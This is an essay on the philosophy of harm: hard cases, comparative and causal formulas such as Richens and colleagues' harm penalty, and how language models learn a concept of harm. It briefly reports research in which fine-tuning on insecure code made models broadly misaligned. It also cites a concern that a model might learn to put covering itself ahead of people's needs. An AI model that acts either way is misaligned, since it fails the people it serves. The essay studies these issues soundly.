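# Hard cases in what counts as harm, and how AI systems learn them

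## Four kinds of hard case, and how a model acquires a concept of harm

To harm someone is, roughly, to make things go badly for them. Ethics, medicine and law all use the idea. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) finds it in the Hippocratic oath, environmental policy and the foundations of classical liberalism, but notes that it is not immediately clear what people mean by it. Companies train language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to avoid harm, so the models have to learn some idea of what it is.

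The unclarity usually does not matter, because nobody needs a theory to see that breaking a person's arm harms them. A hard case is one where ordinary examples like this do not settle whether anyone is harmed. Four hard cases, each with a short name, represent different long-running disputes.

In the Manuscript case, a writer dies leaving two finished novels and a request that they be published. The executor, who promised to arrange this, burns them. The philosopher Thomas Nagel thought breaking a deathbed promise was wrong simply because it is "an injury to the dead man". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) quotes this remark and also describes considerable resistance to it.

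In the Dust case, a builder has a worker cut boards that give off a fine powder. The worker feels nothing at the time and later changes trades, but falls ill thirty years later from the powder inhaled that week. The encyclopedia's entry on death gives a milder example, in which someone catches the flu but doesn't feel symptoms until later. Catching it is bad for that person, but it would be odd to say that they are worse off from the moment of infection.

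In the Early Child, a person conceives now, during a bad stretch, when waiting two years would have meant a child with an easier life. The child who is born has a hard life, though one worth having. But the later child would have been a different person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains that sperm and egg cells do not survive for long, so a delay of months means a different pair, and even a split-second delay would probably mean that a different sperm cell fertilized the egg. Waiting would not have given this child a better start, because this child would never have existed.

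In the Empty Cradle case, a pollutant makes a couple infertile. They would otherwise have had a happy child. The couple plainly lose something, but it is disputed whether the child, who never exists, is harmed. Jan Narveson expressed one side of this dispute by saying that people favour "making people happy" but are neutral about "making happy people".

Whether these acts are wrong is a separate question from whether they harm anyone. Someone can condemn the executor for breaking a promise and still doubt that the writer is harmed.

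### What the cases strain

In ordinary cases of harm, the victim exists, notices the harm, suffers soon after the act, and would otherwise have been better off. Someone who has only seen cases with all four features has had no reason to ask which of them matter.

| Case | Does the victim exist? | Does the victim notice? | Does the bad effect come soon? | Would the victim otherwise have been better off? |
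|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manuscript | Not any more | No | The writer feels none | Disputed |
| Dust | Yes | Decades later | No | Yes |
| Early Child | Not when the parent acts | Yes, as hardship | Over a lifetime | No, that child would not have existed |
| Empty Cradle | Never | No | Nobody is there to feel one | Disputed |

The Dust is the mildest of the four. Few people will deny that the worker suffers harm, and the puzzle is mostly about when the harm occurs. The Early Child is stranger because the child feels real hardship, yet the comparison in the last column fails. That comparison is the whole test under the comparative account, which is the most widely accepted definition of harm and the one Richens and colleagues adopt. It holds that an act harms a person if and only if the person would have been better off without it.

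Judging whether someone is better off requires a measure of what philosophers call well-being, or how well a person's life goes for that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts theories of it into three families. Hedonists hold that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, so only experiences count. Desire theorists hold that it consists in getting what one wants, and on the usual version a desire is fulfilled as long as the wanted thing happens. If a parent wants a daughter to be happy, and she is, the desire is fulfilled even if the parent never hears about it. Objective list theorists hold that some goods, such as knowledge and friendship, improve a life and do not reduce to pleasant experience or satisfied desire.

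The standard objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give a person whatever experiences they most valued, such as writing a great novel, without their knowing that none of it was real. Nozick thought that plugging in for life would be a big mistake, and if so, something besides experience matters. Hedonists can reply that people get more pleasure by valuing activities for their own sake, which would explain why plugging in seems like a mistake even if it isn't. Desire theories can explain what the machine fails to provide, since the person wants to actually write the novel. Peculiar desires are a harder case for these theories. John Rawls described a brilliant mathematician who knows all the options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns, and some people cannot believe that this is the best life for her. Critics call list theories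 élitist because they count things as good for people who neither enjoy nor want them. Some philosophers respond with a hybrid theory, on which the listed goods benefit a person only when they also bring pleasure or satisfy a desire.

The choice of theory matters in the Manuscript case. Burning the novels causes the dead writer no pain, so a hedonist finds no loss, while a desire theorist may find a serious one. The theories agree that the broken arm is a harm, because the victim is in pain, did not want to be, and has lost the use of a limb.

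### Where a model's concept comes from

A language model is a program with a very large set of adjustable numbers. In the first phase of its training, called pretraining, it receives passages of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the one that actually came next. Much of the text comes from the web. In its account of Claude Opus 5, a model from 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes gathering public pages with its own crawler.

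Any concept of harm a model acquires during pretraining is a by-product of predicting how people write, since nobody gives it a definition. Harm comes up in accident reports, court judgments, medical leaflets, novels and quarrels. To predict such text well, the model has to track which events people describe as hurting someone, whom they blame, and what tends to happen next.

A pretrained model will continue a cruel text as readily as a kind one, so developers fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. In one common method, people called raters or annotators read two replies to the same request and choose the better or less harmful one. Training then makes replies like the chosen ones more likely. Anthropic uses crowd workers for these comparisons, as well as for safety evaluation and adversarial testing. A choice between two replies reveals very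 little about the rater's reasons. If a rater rejects a reply about mixing household chemicals, the record does not show whether they objected to pain, lasting injury or just an alarming tone.

Some developers also use written principles in training. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that Anthropic wants its models to have. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses the text to make synthetic training data and to rank responses. *Anthropic Unveils New Constitution for Claude Emphasizing Understanding Over Rule Following* describes a training step in which the model uses the principles to criticise and revise its own answers.

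Askell and colleagues mostly describe harm through lists. Harms to the world can be physical, psychological, financial or societal, and they can fall on users, third parties, non-human beings or society at large. Eight considerations affect how much weight a possible harm deserves, including its probability, its severity and reversibility, the number of people it affects, whether anyone consented, and whether Claude is the proximate cause. One involves a comparison, namely how much difference Claude's help makes when, say, the information is freely available. None of the eight concerns how long the harm takes to arrive or whether the victim would otherwise have existed.

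Askell and colleagues generally intend ethical words to mean what they normally mean in context, and they would rather Claude not delay decisions to clarify them further. This policy is sensible for most requests, since people who act well rarely begin by defining their terms. But it leaves the model relying on ordinary usage, which is unclear in the hard cases. Zvi Mowshowitz raises a related worry in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* that what people traditionally count as ethics may fit past circumstances too closely, while models will increasingly face situations where intuition is less trustworthy.

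### What it means for the concept to generalize

No training set covers every situation, so it matters what a model does with inputs unlike those it trained on. Researchers call a difference between training and test examples a distribution shift. A model generalizes when what it learned carries over to the new examples. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) offers a working definition for behavioural traits, under which a trait generalizes if fine-tuning a model on replies that display it in one domain causes the model to display it in others. By that standard, care about harm would generalize if a model fine-tuned only on careful replies to questions about poisons also became careful about, for instance, bridge inspections.

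Training a model on a narrow task can change its behavior far beyond that task. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes two examples from Betley and colleagues. Fine-tuning on insecure computer code left models misaligned across many unrelated domains, and training a model to give nineteenth-century names for birds led it to act as if it came from that century in other contexts too. Askell and colleagues worry that badly chosen rules could have a similar effect. For example, they think training Claude to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this doesn't help the person, might teach it to put covering itself ahead of meeting people's needs.

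It remains unclear how predictable any of this is. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* found a fairly regular relation, in several families of models, between how often a trait appeared in the trained domain and how often it appeared elsewhere. But *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) took copies of a model saved at different points in pretraining and fine-tuned them on the same insecure code, which made some copies more misaligned and others slightly safer. So what a model learns from examples also depends on its state before it sees them.

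### Why ordinary examples do not settle which concept a model has

Suppose a learner sees thousands of correctly labeled descriptions, half of them of punches, thefts and poisonings and half of harmless acts. Several rules would fit these examples. The learner might count an act as harmful if someone is soon in distress, if someone suffers at any time afterwards, or if someone's wish is thwarted. It might instead check whether someone ends up in a bad condition such as pain or disability, whatever the alternative was, or whether someone ends up worse off than they would otherwise have been. A much cruder rule would check only for words about violence and injury. A broken arm counts as harm under all of these rules, so a million more examples like it would give the learner no reason to prefer one rule to another.

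The rules give different answers in the hard cases. A rule about prompt distress does not count the Dust as harm, but a rule about suffering at any time does. Neither counts the Manuscript as harm to the writer, though a rule about thwarted wishes does. In the Early Child, a rule about bad conditions can count the child's hardship as harm, but a rule that requires comparison with a better alternative cannot, because the child had none. The vocabulary rule could give either answer in every case, depending on whether the description includes words such as "lungs" or "flames".

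Language models have relied on crude shortcuts before. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) cites HANS, a test of judging whether one sentence follows from another, which McCoy and colleagues built in 2019. They designed its examples so that models relying on superficial cues would get them wrong, and the test showed that models did rely on such cues.

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports a more controlled version. The experimenters trained models on tasks with an underlying rule and varied how strongly particular words were tied to particular roles in it. When each word always had the same role, a model could succeed in training either by memorizing the pairings or by learning the rule. To tell which it had done, the experimenters reversed the pairings, so that memorization gave the wrong answer. Models trained with fixed pairings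 and a vocabulary of only 100 words failed this test, but models trained on larger vocabularies passed it however strong the pairings had been.

That last result is mildly encouraging for harm, since the more varied data favoured the rule even when no training example broke the pairings. But those tasks tested one rule against one shortcut. Harm has several plausible rules, and it is hard to see why more varied examples of punches and thefts should favour a rule based on comparison over one based on bad conditions, or the reverse. The reversed prompts also had correct answers, whereas philosophers don't agree on an answer to the Early Child. A model's answer to that case can therefore help show which concept the model has learned, but not whether it is the right one.

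## The view that harm is being made worse off

On the comparative account, an act harms someone if they would have been better off without it, and benefits them if they would have been worse off. Philosophers usually add "on balance", because one act can make a life worse in some respects and better in others.

Part of the account's appeal is that it covers harms that don't leave the victim badly off. Suppose a jealous colleague burns a letter offering someone a job they would have loved, and that person never learns about the letter and carries on contentedly. Nothing is obviously wrong with their life, and the harm is only apparent when we compare it with the life they would have had. Richens and colleagues give the example of a lottery winner who loses half the jackpot to a thief. The winner still has the other half, so this harm can hardly consist in being in a bad state.

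Surgery is the reverse case. Removing an appendix that would otherwise have burst leaves the patient with a wound and some weeks of soreness, but benefits them on balance. On this account, the size of a harm is the difference between how well the person's life goes and how well it would have gone otherwise. The account leaves open what makes a life go well, so a hedonist and a desire theorist can both use it while disagreeing about whether the dead writer in the Manuscript case was harmed.

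The account still has many critics. Justin Klocksiem, who defends it, lists five serious objections to it in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012). They include pre-emption, the blurred line between harming people and failing to benefit them, and the non-identity problem, which concerns people who would not otherwise have existed.

### A formula for harm

Richens and colleagues turned the comparative account into something a computer can calculate. They start from a structural causal model, which is a set of variables, each with a rule that sets its value based on its direct causes and a random term. The random term stands for everything unmeasured, which in a medical example would be the unmeasured facts about a patient's body. Once those facts are fixed, the rules determine what would happen to the patient under every treatment, including the ones they never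 received. A hospital can't observe all of these outcomes directly, because a patient can't be both treated and untreated.

The model contains the agent's action *a*, the circumstances *x* that the action doesn't affect, and the outcome *y*. A utility function *U* gives a number for how well off the affected person is. The last ingredient is a default action *d*, the thing to compare the actual action with. It might be doing nothing, giving a placebo or following the usual guidelines. The harm that an action caused, given how things turned out, is then:

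h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y′ | a, x, y) × max{0, U(d, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}

Here y′ is an outcome that the default action might have produced, and P is the probability that it would have produced y′ for this particular person, given what actually happened to them. The sum runs over all such outcomes, and the "max" means that only those better than the actual outcome count towards harm. Benefit has the same formula with the subtraction reversed, so only worse outcomes count. The expected harm of an action, before it is taken, is the average of h over its possible outcomes.

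A short theorem links these quantities to ordinary decision theory. For any pair of actual and alternative outcomes, benefit minus harm is simply the difference in utility, since one of the two is always zero. Averaging over all the pairs gives:

expected utility of *a* − expected utility of *d* = expected benefit − expected harm

An agent that only maximizes expected utility is therefore indifferent to causing extra harm if it comes with an equal amount of extra benefit. Richens and colleagues think a decent agent should not be indifferent, so they propose a harm-penalized utility, V = U − λh, where h is the harm and λ (lambda) measures how averse the agent is to causing it. The agent needs 1 + λ units of benefit to justify one unit of harm. For example, it needs two units when λ = 1, and only one when λ = 0, because the penalty disappears.

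### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

Their main example concerns a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Its recovery rate is therefore 0.6 + (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.8. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the remaining 20% through an allergic reaction, so its recovery rate is also 0.8, and survival figures alone don't distinguish the two treatments.

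To calculate harm, Richens and colleagues assume three independent, hidden facts about each patient. Half of patients are robust, meaning they would survive untreated. Of all patients, 40% are resistant to Treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to Treatment 2. Harm here means dying after treatment when one would have lived without it.

Under Treatment 1, a patient dies only if they are both resistant and not robust, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. None of these patients would have survived untreated, so the treatment's expected harm is 0. Under Treatment 2, all the allergic patients die. Half of them are robust and would have survived untreated, so the expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

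| What happens | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lives, and would have lived untreated | 50 | 40 |
| Lives, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Dies, and would have died untreated | 20 | 10 |
| Dies, but would have lived untreated | 0 | 10 |

The second row is the benefit and the last row is the harm. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both treatments (0.3 − 0 and 0.4 − 0.1), which equals the improvement on the untreated survival rate of 0.5, as the theorem requires. With λ = 1, Treatment 1 scores 0.8 and Treatment 2 scores 0.7, so an agent would choose Treatment 1. If only Treatment 2 were available, the agent would prefer it to doing nothing until λ reached 3, where its score would fall to 0.5, the same as leaving everyone untreated.

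According to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically favour Treatment 1. It is less clear that patients should, because a patient who only wants to live, and who can't find out whether they are robust or allergic, has an 80% chance of surviving with either treatment. The penalty seems to reflect a view about the doctor's responsibility, that it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save them.

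Aversion to harm is also different from aversion to risk. In another of their examples, an AI assistant manages Alice's $80 investment, which has an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. The assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant that maximizes the expected return multiplies by 20, so if Alice would have lost $100, she now loses $2,000. One that penalizes variance either enlarges the investment or cancels it, depending on the size of the penalty. It never makes the $10 trade, because the trade doesn't reduce the variance. One that penalizes harm makes the trade once λ is above about 12, since losses that Alice would have suffered anyway don't count as harm by the assistant.

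They also applied the penalty to the antipsychotic aripiprazole, using a model of how symptoms respond to dose. A λ of 100 lowered the best dose from 19.3 to 17.3 milligrams a day. Near the best dose, giving up 2% of the drug's effect removed 90% of the harm.

### What the outcomes leave open

The figure of 0.1 depends on the assumption that allergy and robustness are independent. If only patients who would have died anyway were allergic, Treatment 2 would cause no harm. If only robust patients were allergic, its harm would be 0.2. The survival rates would be the same in every case, so even a perfect trial comparing Treatment 2 with no treatment could not show which case is true. The zero for Treatment 1 also depends on information beyond the survival rates, namely that the treatment leaves uncured patients as they were.

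The paper's most ambitious claim rests on this gap between outcomes and harm. Richens and colleagues call an objective "factual" if it scores an action using only the circumstances, the action and the outcome. They prove that, under fairly weak conditions, any factual objective will favour needlessly harmful actions after some change in the environment, even if the agent retrains in the new environment. For example, Treatment 2 might have a harm of 0.2 in one hospital and 0 in another, while a third treatment also saves 80% of patients and has a harm of 0.1 in both. The two hospitals' records of treatments and outcomes would look identical, so a factual objective must rank the treatments the same way in both, even though Treatment 2 is more harmful than the third treatment in the first hospital and less harmful in the second.

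They apply this theorem to training on human feedback, provided the feedback is turned into a score for outcomes. This should worry anyone who hopes that enough ratings will teach a model to avoid harm as they define it. But the theorem shows only that some bad change exists, not how often one would occur, and it assumes their definition of harm.

More recent work applies the same definitions to AI agents. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* what an observer can infer about an agent's beliefs by watching its decisions and their results. They treat the agent as if a causal model guided it. They assume that this model correctly predicts the effects of the agent's decisions in an environment familiar to the agent, and that the agent chooses the option that is best according to the model.

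For outcomes that are either good or bad, they show that behaviour limits how much harm the agent can believe a decision causes. The believed harm can't exceed either the share of people who do badly under the decision or the share who would do well under the default. In the two-treatment example these shares are 0.2 and 0.5, so the believed harm of either treatment is between 0 and 0.2. One agent might believe that Treatment 2 kills only patients who would have died anyway, and another that it kills only patients who would otherwise have survived. If both agents only maximize survival, they will behave identically.

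Prediction gets harder when the environment changes. Bellot and colleagues describe a medical AI that has correctly learned the effects of two treatments, and then has to treat patients taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure fixed. They construct two internal models that give the same results for everything observed so far but lead to opposite treatments for these patients. Researchers can at least ask a language model what would have happened otherwise, which gives extra evidence, although its answers may not match whatever guides its choices.

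### When something else would have done the same damage

The best-known objection to the comparative account is what philosophers call the pre-emption problem. Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, pre-empting Eve, who would otherwise have stolen them a moment later. Bob would have lost the clubs either way, so by the simple comparison Alice didn't harm him, which almost nobody believes.

Richens and colleagues reply that Alice's act affects Bob along two causal paths. It takes his clubs, and it stops Eve from taking them. When people say that Alice harmed Bob, they mean the direct path. So one can calculate the harm by comparing what happened with a case in which Alice doesn't steal the clubs and Eve still doesn't either. Bob keeps his clubs in that case, so Alice's theft counts as a harm.

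It is hard to know when to do this. Richens and colleagues discuss two stories with the same causal structure. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who is too far away to stop her, shoots him so that he dies painlessly. Many people think that Alice harms Bob in the robbery but not in the shooting. Richens and colleagues get both answers by counting only the direct path for the robbery and every path for the shooting. They defend this by saying that "did Alice harm Bob?" is two questions. Perhaps it is, but the equations are the same in both stories, so something outside the model has to determine which question matters.

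Philosophers have also tried to repair the account without causal models. Immerman, in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, defends a version of the comparison meant to solve the preemption problem. *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* attributes the problem to judging every act by the same criterion, and proposes considering only the relevant alternatives. None of these repairs has become standard.

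### A rival definition from the theory of causation

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, think the objection reveals a mistake that theorists of causation have already corrected. They use an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley. Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him if he had still been alive, so he would have died even without the heart attack. Yet the heart attack plainly caused his death. Under their preferred theory of causation, we may imagine the cause away while keeping some other facts as they actually were. If we remove the heart attack but keep the fact that the cannonball didn't kill Batman, he lives.

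Their definition of harm adds a default utility, a level of well-being that serves as the normal standard for the situation. An act harms someone if two conditions hold:

- The person ends up below the default utility.
- Doing this act rather than some alternative caused the actual outcome rather than a better one.

An act is *strictly* harmful if, in addition, the alternative would not really have turned out worse for the person.

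Beckers and colleagues apply this to a self-driving car that finds a stationary vehicle in its path. The self-driving car would hit the vehicle in eight seconds, but its driver, Bob, needs ten seconds to take over. The car steers into a safety fence and injures him, though less badly than the collision would have. If the car's only options were to steer into the fence or do nothing, it harmed Bob but didn't strictly harm him. Bob says that if the car had alerted him, he could have swerved around the vehicle unhurt. If the model includes that option and Bob is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him. Beckers and colleagues don't claim to settle the dispute between Bob and the manufacturer, but they think it is useful to show exactly what the two disagree about.

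The rival definitions lead to different verdicts about a drowning soldier, a case that Richens and colleagues devised as a counterexample. An officer on the riverbank could swim out and rescue him. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays put, and the soldier is shot dead. Richens and colleagues conclude that the officer did him no harm, since he would have died anyway. But the rival definition allows us to hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter didn't fire. If the officer had then attempted a rescue, the second sharpshooter wouldn't have fired either, and the soldier would have lived. Under that definition, the officer's inaction caused the death and counts as a harm.

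Most people would probably side with Richens and colleagues here. But Batman would also have died anyway, and in his case that seems not to matter. To get both cases right, a definition has to treat them differently, which requires a reason for choosing one causal path over another. Beckers and colleagues complain that Richens and colleagues don't give a principled one.

The definitions also differ on the two treatments. Beckers and colleagues allow a comparison with any alternative in the model, which for a patient on Treatment 1 can include Treatment 2. If survival is the default utility and the hidden facts are independent, Treatment 1 harms 16 patients in a hundred, because 20 die on it and 80% of those are not allergic and would have lived on Treatment 2. Treatment 2 also harms 16, because 20 die on it and 80% of those would have lived on Treatment 1. The two treatments therefore count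 as equally harmful, which removes the difference that Richens and colleagues set out to capture. A modeller could restore it by leaving the other treatment out of the alternatives, but would need a reason to.

### Failing to benefit, and not being brilliant

Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so if harm is being made worse off than one would otherwise have been, Batman has harmed him. This seems wrong, because Batman has only failed to do something nice. In the version that *Harm: Omission, Preemption, Freedom* takes from Bradley, Batman has already bought the clubs for Robin, and the Joker talks him out of handing them over. Batman still doesn't seem to have harmed Robin, but it is less clear that the Joker hasn't.

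Klocksiem has suggested separating the claim that there is harm from the claim that someone has *done* harm. Perhaps Robin's missing out on the clubs is a harm of a sort, but not something that Batman did to him. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg raise three sets of problems for this reply in *Doing Harm*. Even if the reply works, it implies that Robin suffers a harm whenever someone decides against giving him a present, which would make harm very common.

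Researchers who use causal models have a simpler answer. Richens and colleagues take Batman keeping his clubs as the natural default. Since he does keep them, his action is compared with itself, and the harm is zero. If he were a shop assistant and Robin had already paid, the default would be to hand the clubs over, and keeping them would be a harm. Beckers and colleagues use a default utility in a similar way. They compare a diner who leaves no tip in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, with a diner who leaves none in a European country where nobody expects a tip. The two cases have the same causal structure, but only the American waiter falls below the default utility.

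The same difficulty arises on a larger scale when people lack something good but don't seem to be harmed by the lack. Most people are not brilliant, and many of them would be better off if they were, but it would be odd to say that they are suffering a harm. A defender can reply that the comparative account is about acts and events, and ordinary intelligence is neither. This answers cases that involve no act or event, but not the case of parents who could have paid for a superb tutor and bought a boat instead. Their child misses out on something valuable that a different decision would have provided, much like the person whose job offer was burnt. To count burning the letter as a harm but not buying the boat, the account needs some standard for what the person was due or could normally expect. The question also matters for death, if death harms people by depriving them of good years.

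The comparative account, which compares each act to whatever would have happened without it, has a subtler problem. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg hold that an act that harms someone can't leave them much better off than an alternative that would have benefited them. The comparative account violates this principle. Suppose a woman has options that would leave her with 100, 90, 10 or 0 units of well-being. On this account, taking the 90 harms her if she would otherwise have taken the 100, and taking the 10 benefits her if she would otherwise have taken the 0. The harmful choice therefore leaves her 80 units better off than the beneficial one.

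Neil Feit replies that the argument relies on a dubious way of working out what she would otherwise have done. He also thinks defenders can reject the rule by appealing to plural harm, the idea that several events can harm someone together even if none does alone. A fixed default avoids the problem more directly, because it compares every option with the same baseline, and an option below that baseline can't be better than one above it.

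### Why the default matters so much

The amount of harm therefore depends on the default, which the formula doesn't specify. Suppose a patient with the disease is left untreated. If a passing stranger leaves them untreated, the natural default is no treatment, and the harm is zero. If a doctor does so when the guidelines require Treatment 1, the default is Treatment 1. The expected harm is then the chance that a patient would die untreated but live on Treatment 1, which is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The two cases differ only in the duty to treat, since the patient's prospects are the same in both.

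Beckers and colleagues object that this can miss real harms. Suppose a doctor prescribes the drug that guidelines recommend, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. If following the guidelines is the default, the formula gives zero harm, yet the doctor clearly harmed the patient, even though the doctor wasn't to blame. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a point of comparison and needn't be the right thing to do. Someone asking whether the drug harmed the patient should compare taking the drug with not taking it.

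This seems a fair reply, but it means that the person applying the formula must already know which comparison to make. In the golf club case, Richens and colleagues choose the comparison by asking whether Alice or Batman had an obligation to hand over the clubs. That is fine for measuring harm, but it becomes circular if the harm is then supposed to explain the obligation. For a chatbot answering a question about poisons, the default could be a refusal or whatever the user would have found with a search engine. The same answer might look quite harmful compared with a refusal and nearly harmless compared with the search results.

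Changing the default from one comparison to the next creates further trouble. In *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025), three imaginary options for latent tuberculosis form a circle:

| Option | Results |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die, 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis, 1/2 recover with side effects |
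| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multidrug-resistant tuberculosis, 1/6 recover without side effects |

Sawant and Stensrud rank the outcomes from worst to best as death, extensive resistance, multidrug resistance, latent disease, recovery with side effects and full recovery. At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Someone who switches whenever a new treatment helps at least as many patients as it harms will therefore go from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then to weak ones. But at least two thirds of patients would do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics.

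The circle arises because this method counts the patients harmed and ignores how badly each one is harmed. Richens and colleagues' measure includes the size of each loss. By their theorem, benefit minus harm equals a difference in expected utility, and such differences can't form a circle. The objection is stronger against methods that only count the people harmed. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which applies these ideas to systems that learn by trial and error, defines both a harm rate and a harm value but concentrates on the rate, the proportion of individuals who do worse under one action than under another. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to drop the comparison between a patient's two possible outcomes and define harm by expected utility alone. That removes the circle, but it also makes Treatment 1 and Treatment 2 equally good again.

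### A missing number

All these versions of the comparison assume that the person has some level of well-being in both courses of events. The formula subtracts one utility from the other, so it requires both. In the Dust case, it is easy, at least in principle, to assign the worker one utility for a life with the illness and another for a life without it.

In the Early Child case, suppose the child's life is worth 40, on a scale where anything above zero is worth having. If the parent had waited, this child would never have existed, so it is unclear what number, if any, describes how well off they would have been. Using the later child's well-being, say 70, would give a harm of 30, but the formula is meant to compare one person's well-being in two outcomes, not the well-being of two different people. Without a number for this child, the formula gives no answer.

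Scoring non-existence as zero gives the formula an answer in both cases, but many people who like the answer for the Early Child will dislike the one for the Empty Cradle. The harm to the Early Child is max{0, 0 − 40}, which is zero, and the parent has given the child a benefit of 40. In the Empty Cradle case, the child doesn't exist in the actual world, so the actual world gets the zero. If the child would have had a life worth 70, the pollutant causes a harm of 70 to somebody who never exists. People who dislike this result could restrict the formula to those who actually exist, but that would be an extra rule with no basis in the formula, and the Early Child's hardship would still not count as a harm. Anyone who thinks the hardship is a harm has to find that harm in the child's actual life, without comparing it to anything.

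## Views that do not compare, and the proposal to give up the concept

On non-comparative accounts of harm, an act harms a person if it causes a bad state such as pain or disability, even if the person would not otherwise have been better off. These accounts start from cases like a broken arm, which hurts and is useless for weeks. Anyone can see that this is bad for the person without working out what would have happened otherwise.

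### Harm as causing a bad state

The simplest non-comparative view is a list of bad states. Harman (2009), in *Harming as Causing Harm*, holds that one person harms another by causing them pain, mental or physical discomfort, disease, deformity, disability or death. These states have to be bad in themselves, not just worse than some alternative. For anyone who wants a further test, she suggests that a bad state is one that is worse in some way than the normal healthy state for a member of the species.

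The list makes some cases easier than they are on the comparative account. If Joe punches Steve a moment before Bill would have, Steve may be no worse off than if Joe hadn't punched him. But on the list account, Joe harmed Steve because he caused him pain, and we don't have to choose an alternative to compare the punch with.

Surgery is a more awkward case, because a surgeon who saves a patient's life also cuts the patient open and causes pain, and so harms the patient according to the list. Harman accepts this. She thinks that the operation is permissible because it prevents a greater harm, and that counting it as a harm helps explain why surgery is a last resort. She admits that her account counts some acts as harming that people wouldn't normally describe that way, but she is interested in whether an act has the kind of effect that gives a strong moral reason against it.

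Seana Shiffrin's case of the falling gold, from a 1999 paper on wrongful life, is meant to show that an act can harm someone even when he gains overall. A rich man wants to share his wealth with the people of a neighbouring island. They are already comfortably off, and he has no way to consult them, so he drops gold bars from a plane. One bar breaks an islander's arm. The islander keeps the gold, which is worth millions, and agrees that he is better off on balance. Shiffrin thinks the donor still harmed him.

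A defender of the comparative account can partly agree. If the bar had landed at the islander's feet, he would have had both the gold and an uninjured arm, so being hit made him worse off. But if the plane had never flown, he would have had neither the injury nor the gold, so the flight, which is what the donor chose, made the islander better off.

Shiffrin and Harman both count the injury against the flight, even if the islander comes out ahead. They argue that preventing a worse harm can justify causing a lesser one, but that providing a good doesn't justify harm in the same way. For example, a rescuer may break an unconscious driver's arm to get them out of a burning car, but a surgeon may not break a healthy patient's arm without consent, even if the operation will greatly benefit the patient.

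Consent may matter a great deal here, since an islander who had agreed to stand under the plane would have little ground for complaint. Harman considers a case in which someone can give a benefit to either Ben or Sally, and Sally wants it even though it will give her a migraine. Harman grants that giving it to Sally can be permissible if the benefit is large enough. She thinks Sally's consent helps justify this but wouldn't be enough alone, and that it also matters that Sally would otherwise go without the benefit.

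### What belongs on the list

Theft is an ordinary harm that Harman's list doesn't cover. The lottery winner who loses half the jackpot to a thief might suffer no pain, disease or disability. Harman can reply that the items on her list are enough for harm but not necessary for it. She takes no stand on whether depriving people of what they are entitled to is as serious as causing them pain.

Death is on the list, but it is hard to see how it qualifies. Johansson and Risberg point out in *A Simple Analysis of Harm* that, on a widely held view, being dead is not bad in itself. If harming someone meant only putting them in a state that is bad in itself, a painless killing would normally be harmless. Death is usually said to be bad for people because it takes good years from them, but that explanation relies on a comparison with the life they would otherwise have had.

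Shiffrin has proposed a single explanation of what such states have in common. She holds that a harm is a condition so contrary or foreign to a person that it seriously conflicts with their will or is far removed from it. Michael Rabenberg, in *Harm* (2015), offers counterexamples. People can certainly harm mice, though mice probably don't have wills. Someone too depressed to want anything is still harmed by a broken arm. Conversely, a parent who orders a child to stop playing in the mud acts against the child's will without harming the child.

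Unconscious victims are less of a problem for Shiffrin, because they would object if they could. Plants and insects have no wills, but she says that people speak of harm to them in an extended sense, while she wants the core notion that matters in moral theory. Rabenberg replies that moral philosophers care a great deal about killing and mutilation, and that animals can suffer both. This seems right, and it suggests that a clash with the will can be one bad thing about a harm but isn't what makes it a harm.

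Another objection, which Harman credits to the philosopher Matthew Hanser, concerns partial cures. A nearly blind patient has an operation and can then make out shapes and colours, but not fine details. The surgeon caused this new state, which is still bad, yet it would be odd to say the surgeon harmed the patient.

Her reply depends on how the operation works. If a laser repairs the retina but distorts the nerves behind it, the surgeon has removed one impairment and caused another, and causing the new one is a justified harm. But the surgeon might only scrape away some of the fatty tissue covering the retina. In that case the patient was visually impaired all along, so the surgeon didn't cause the impairment and there is no harm.

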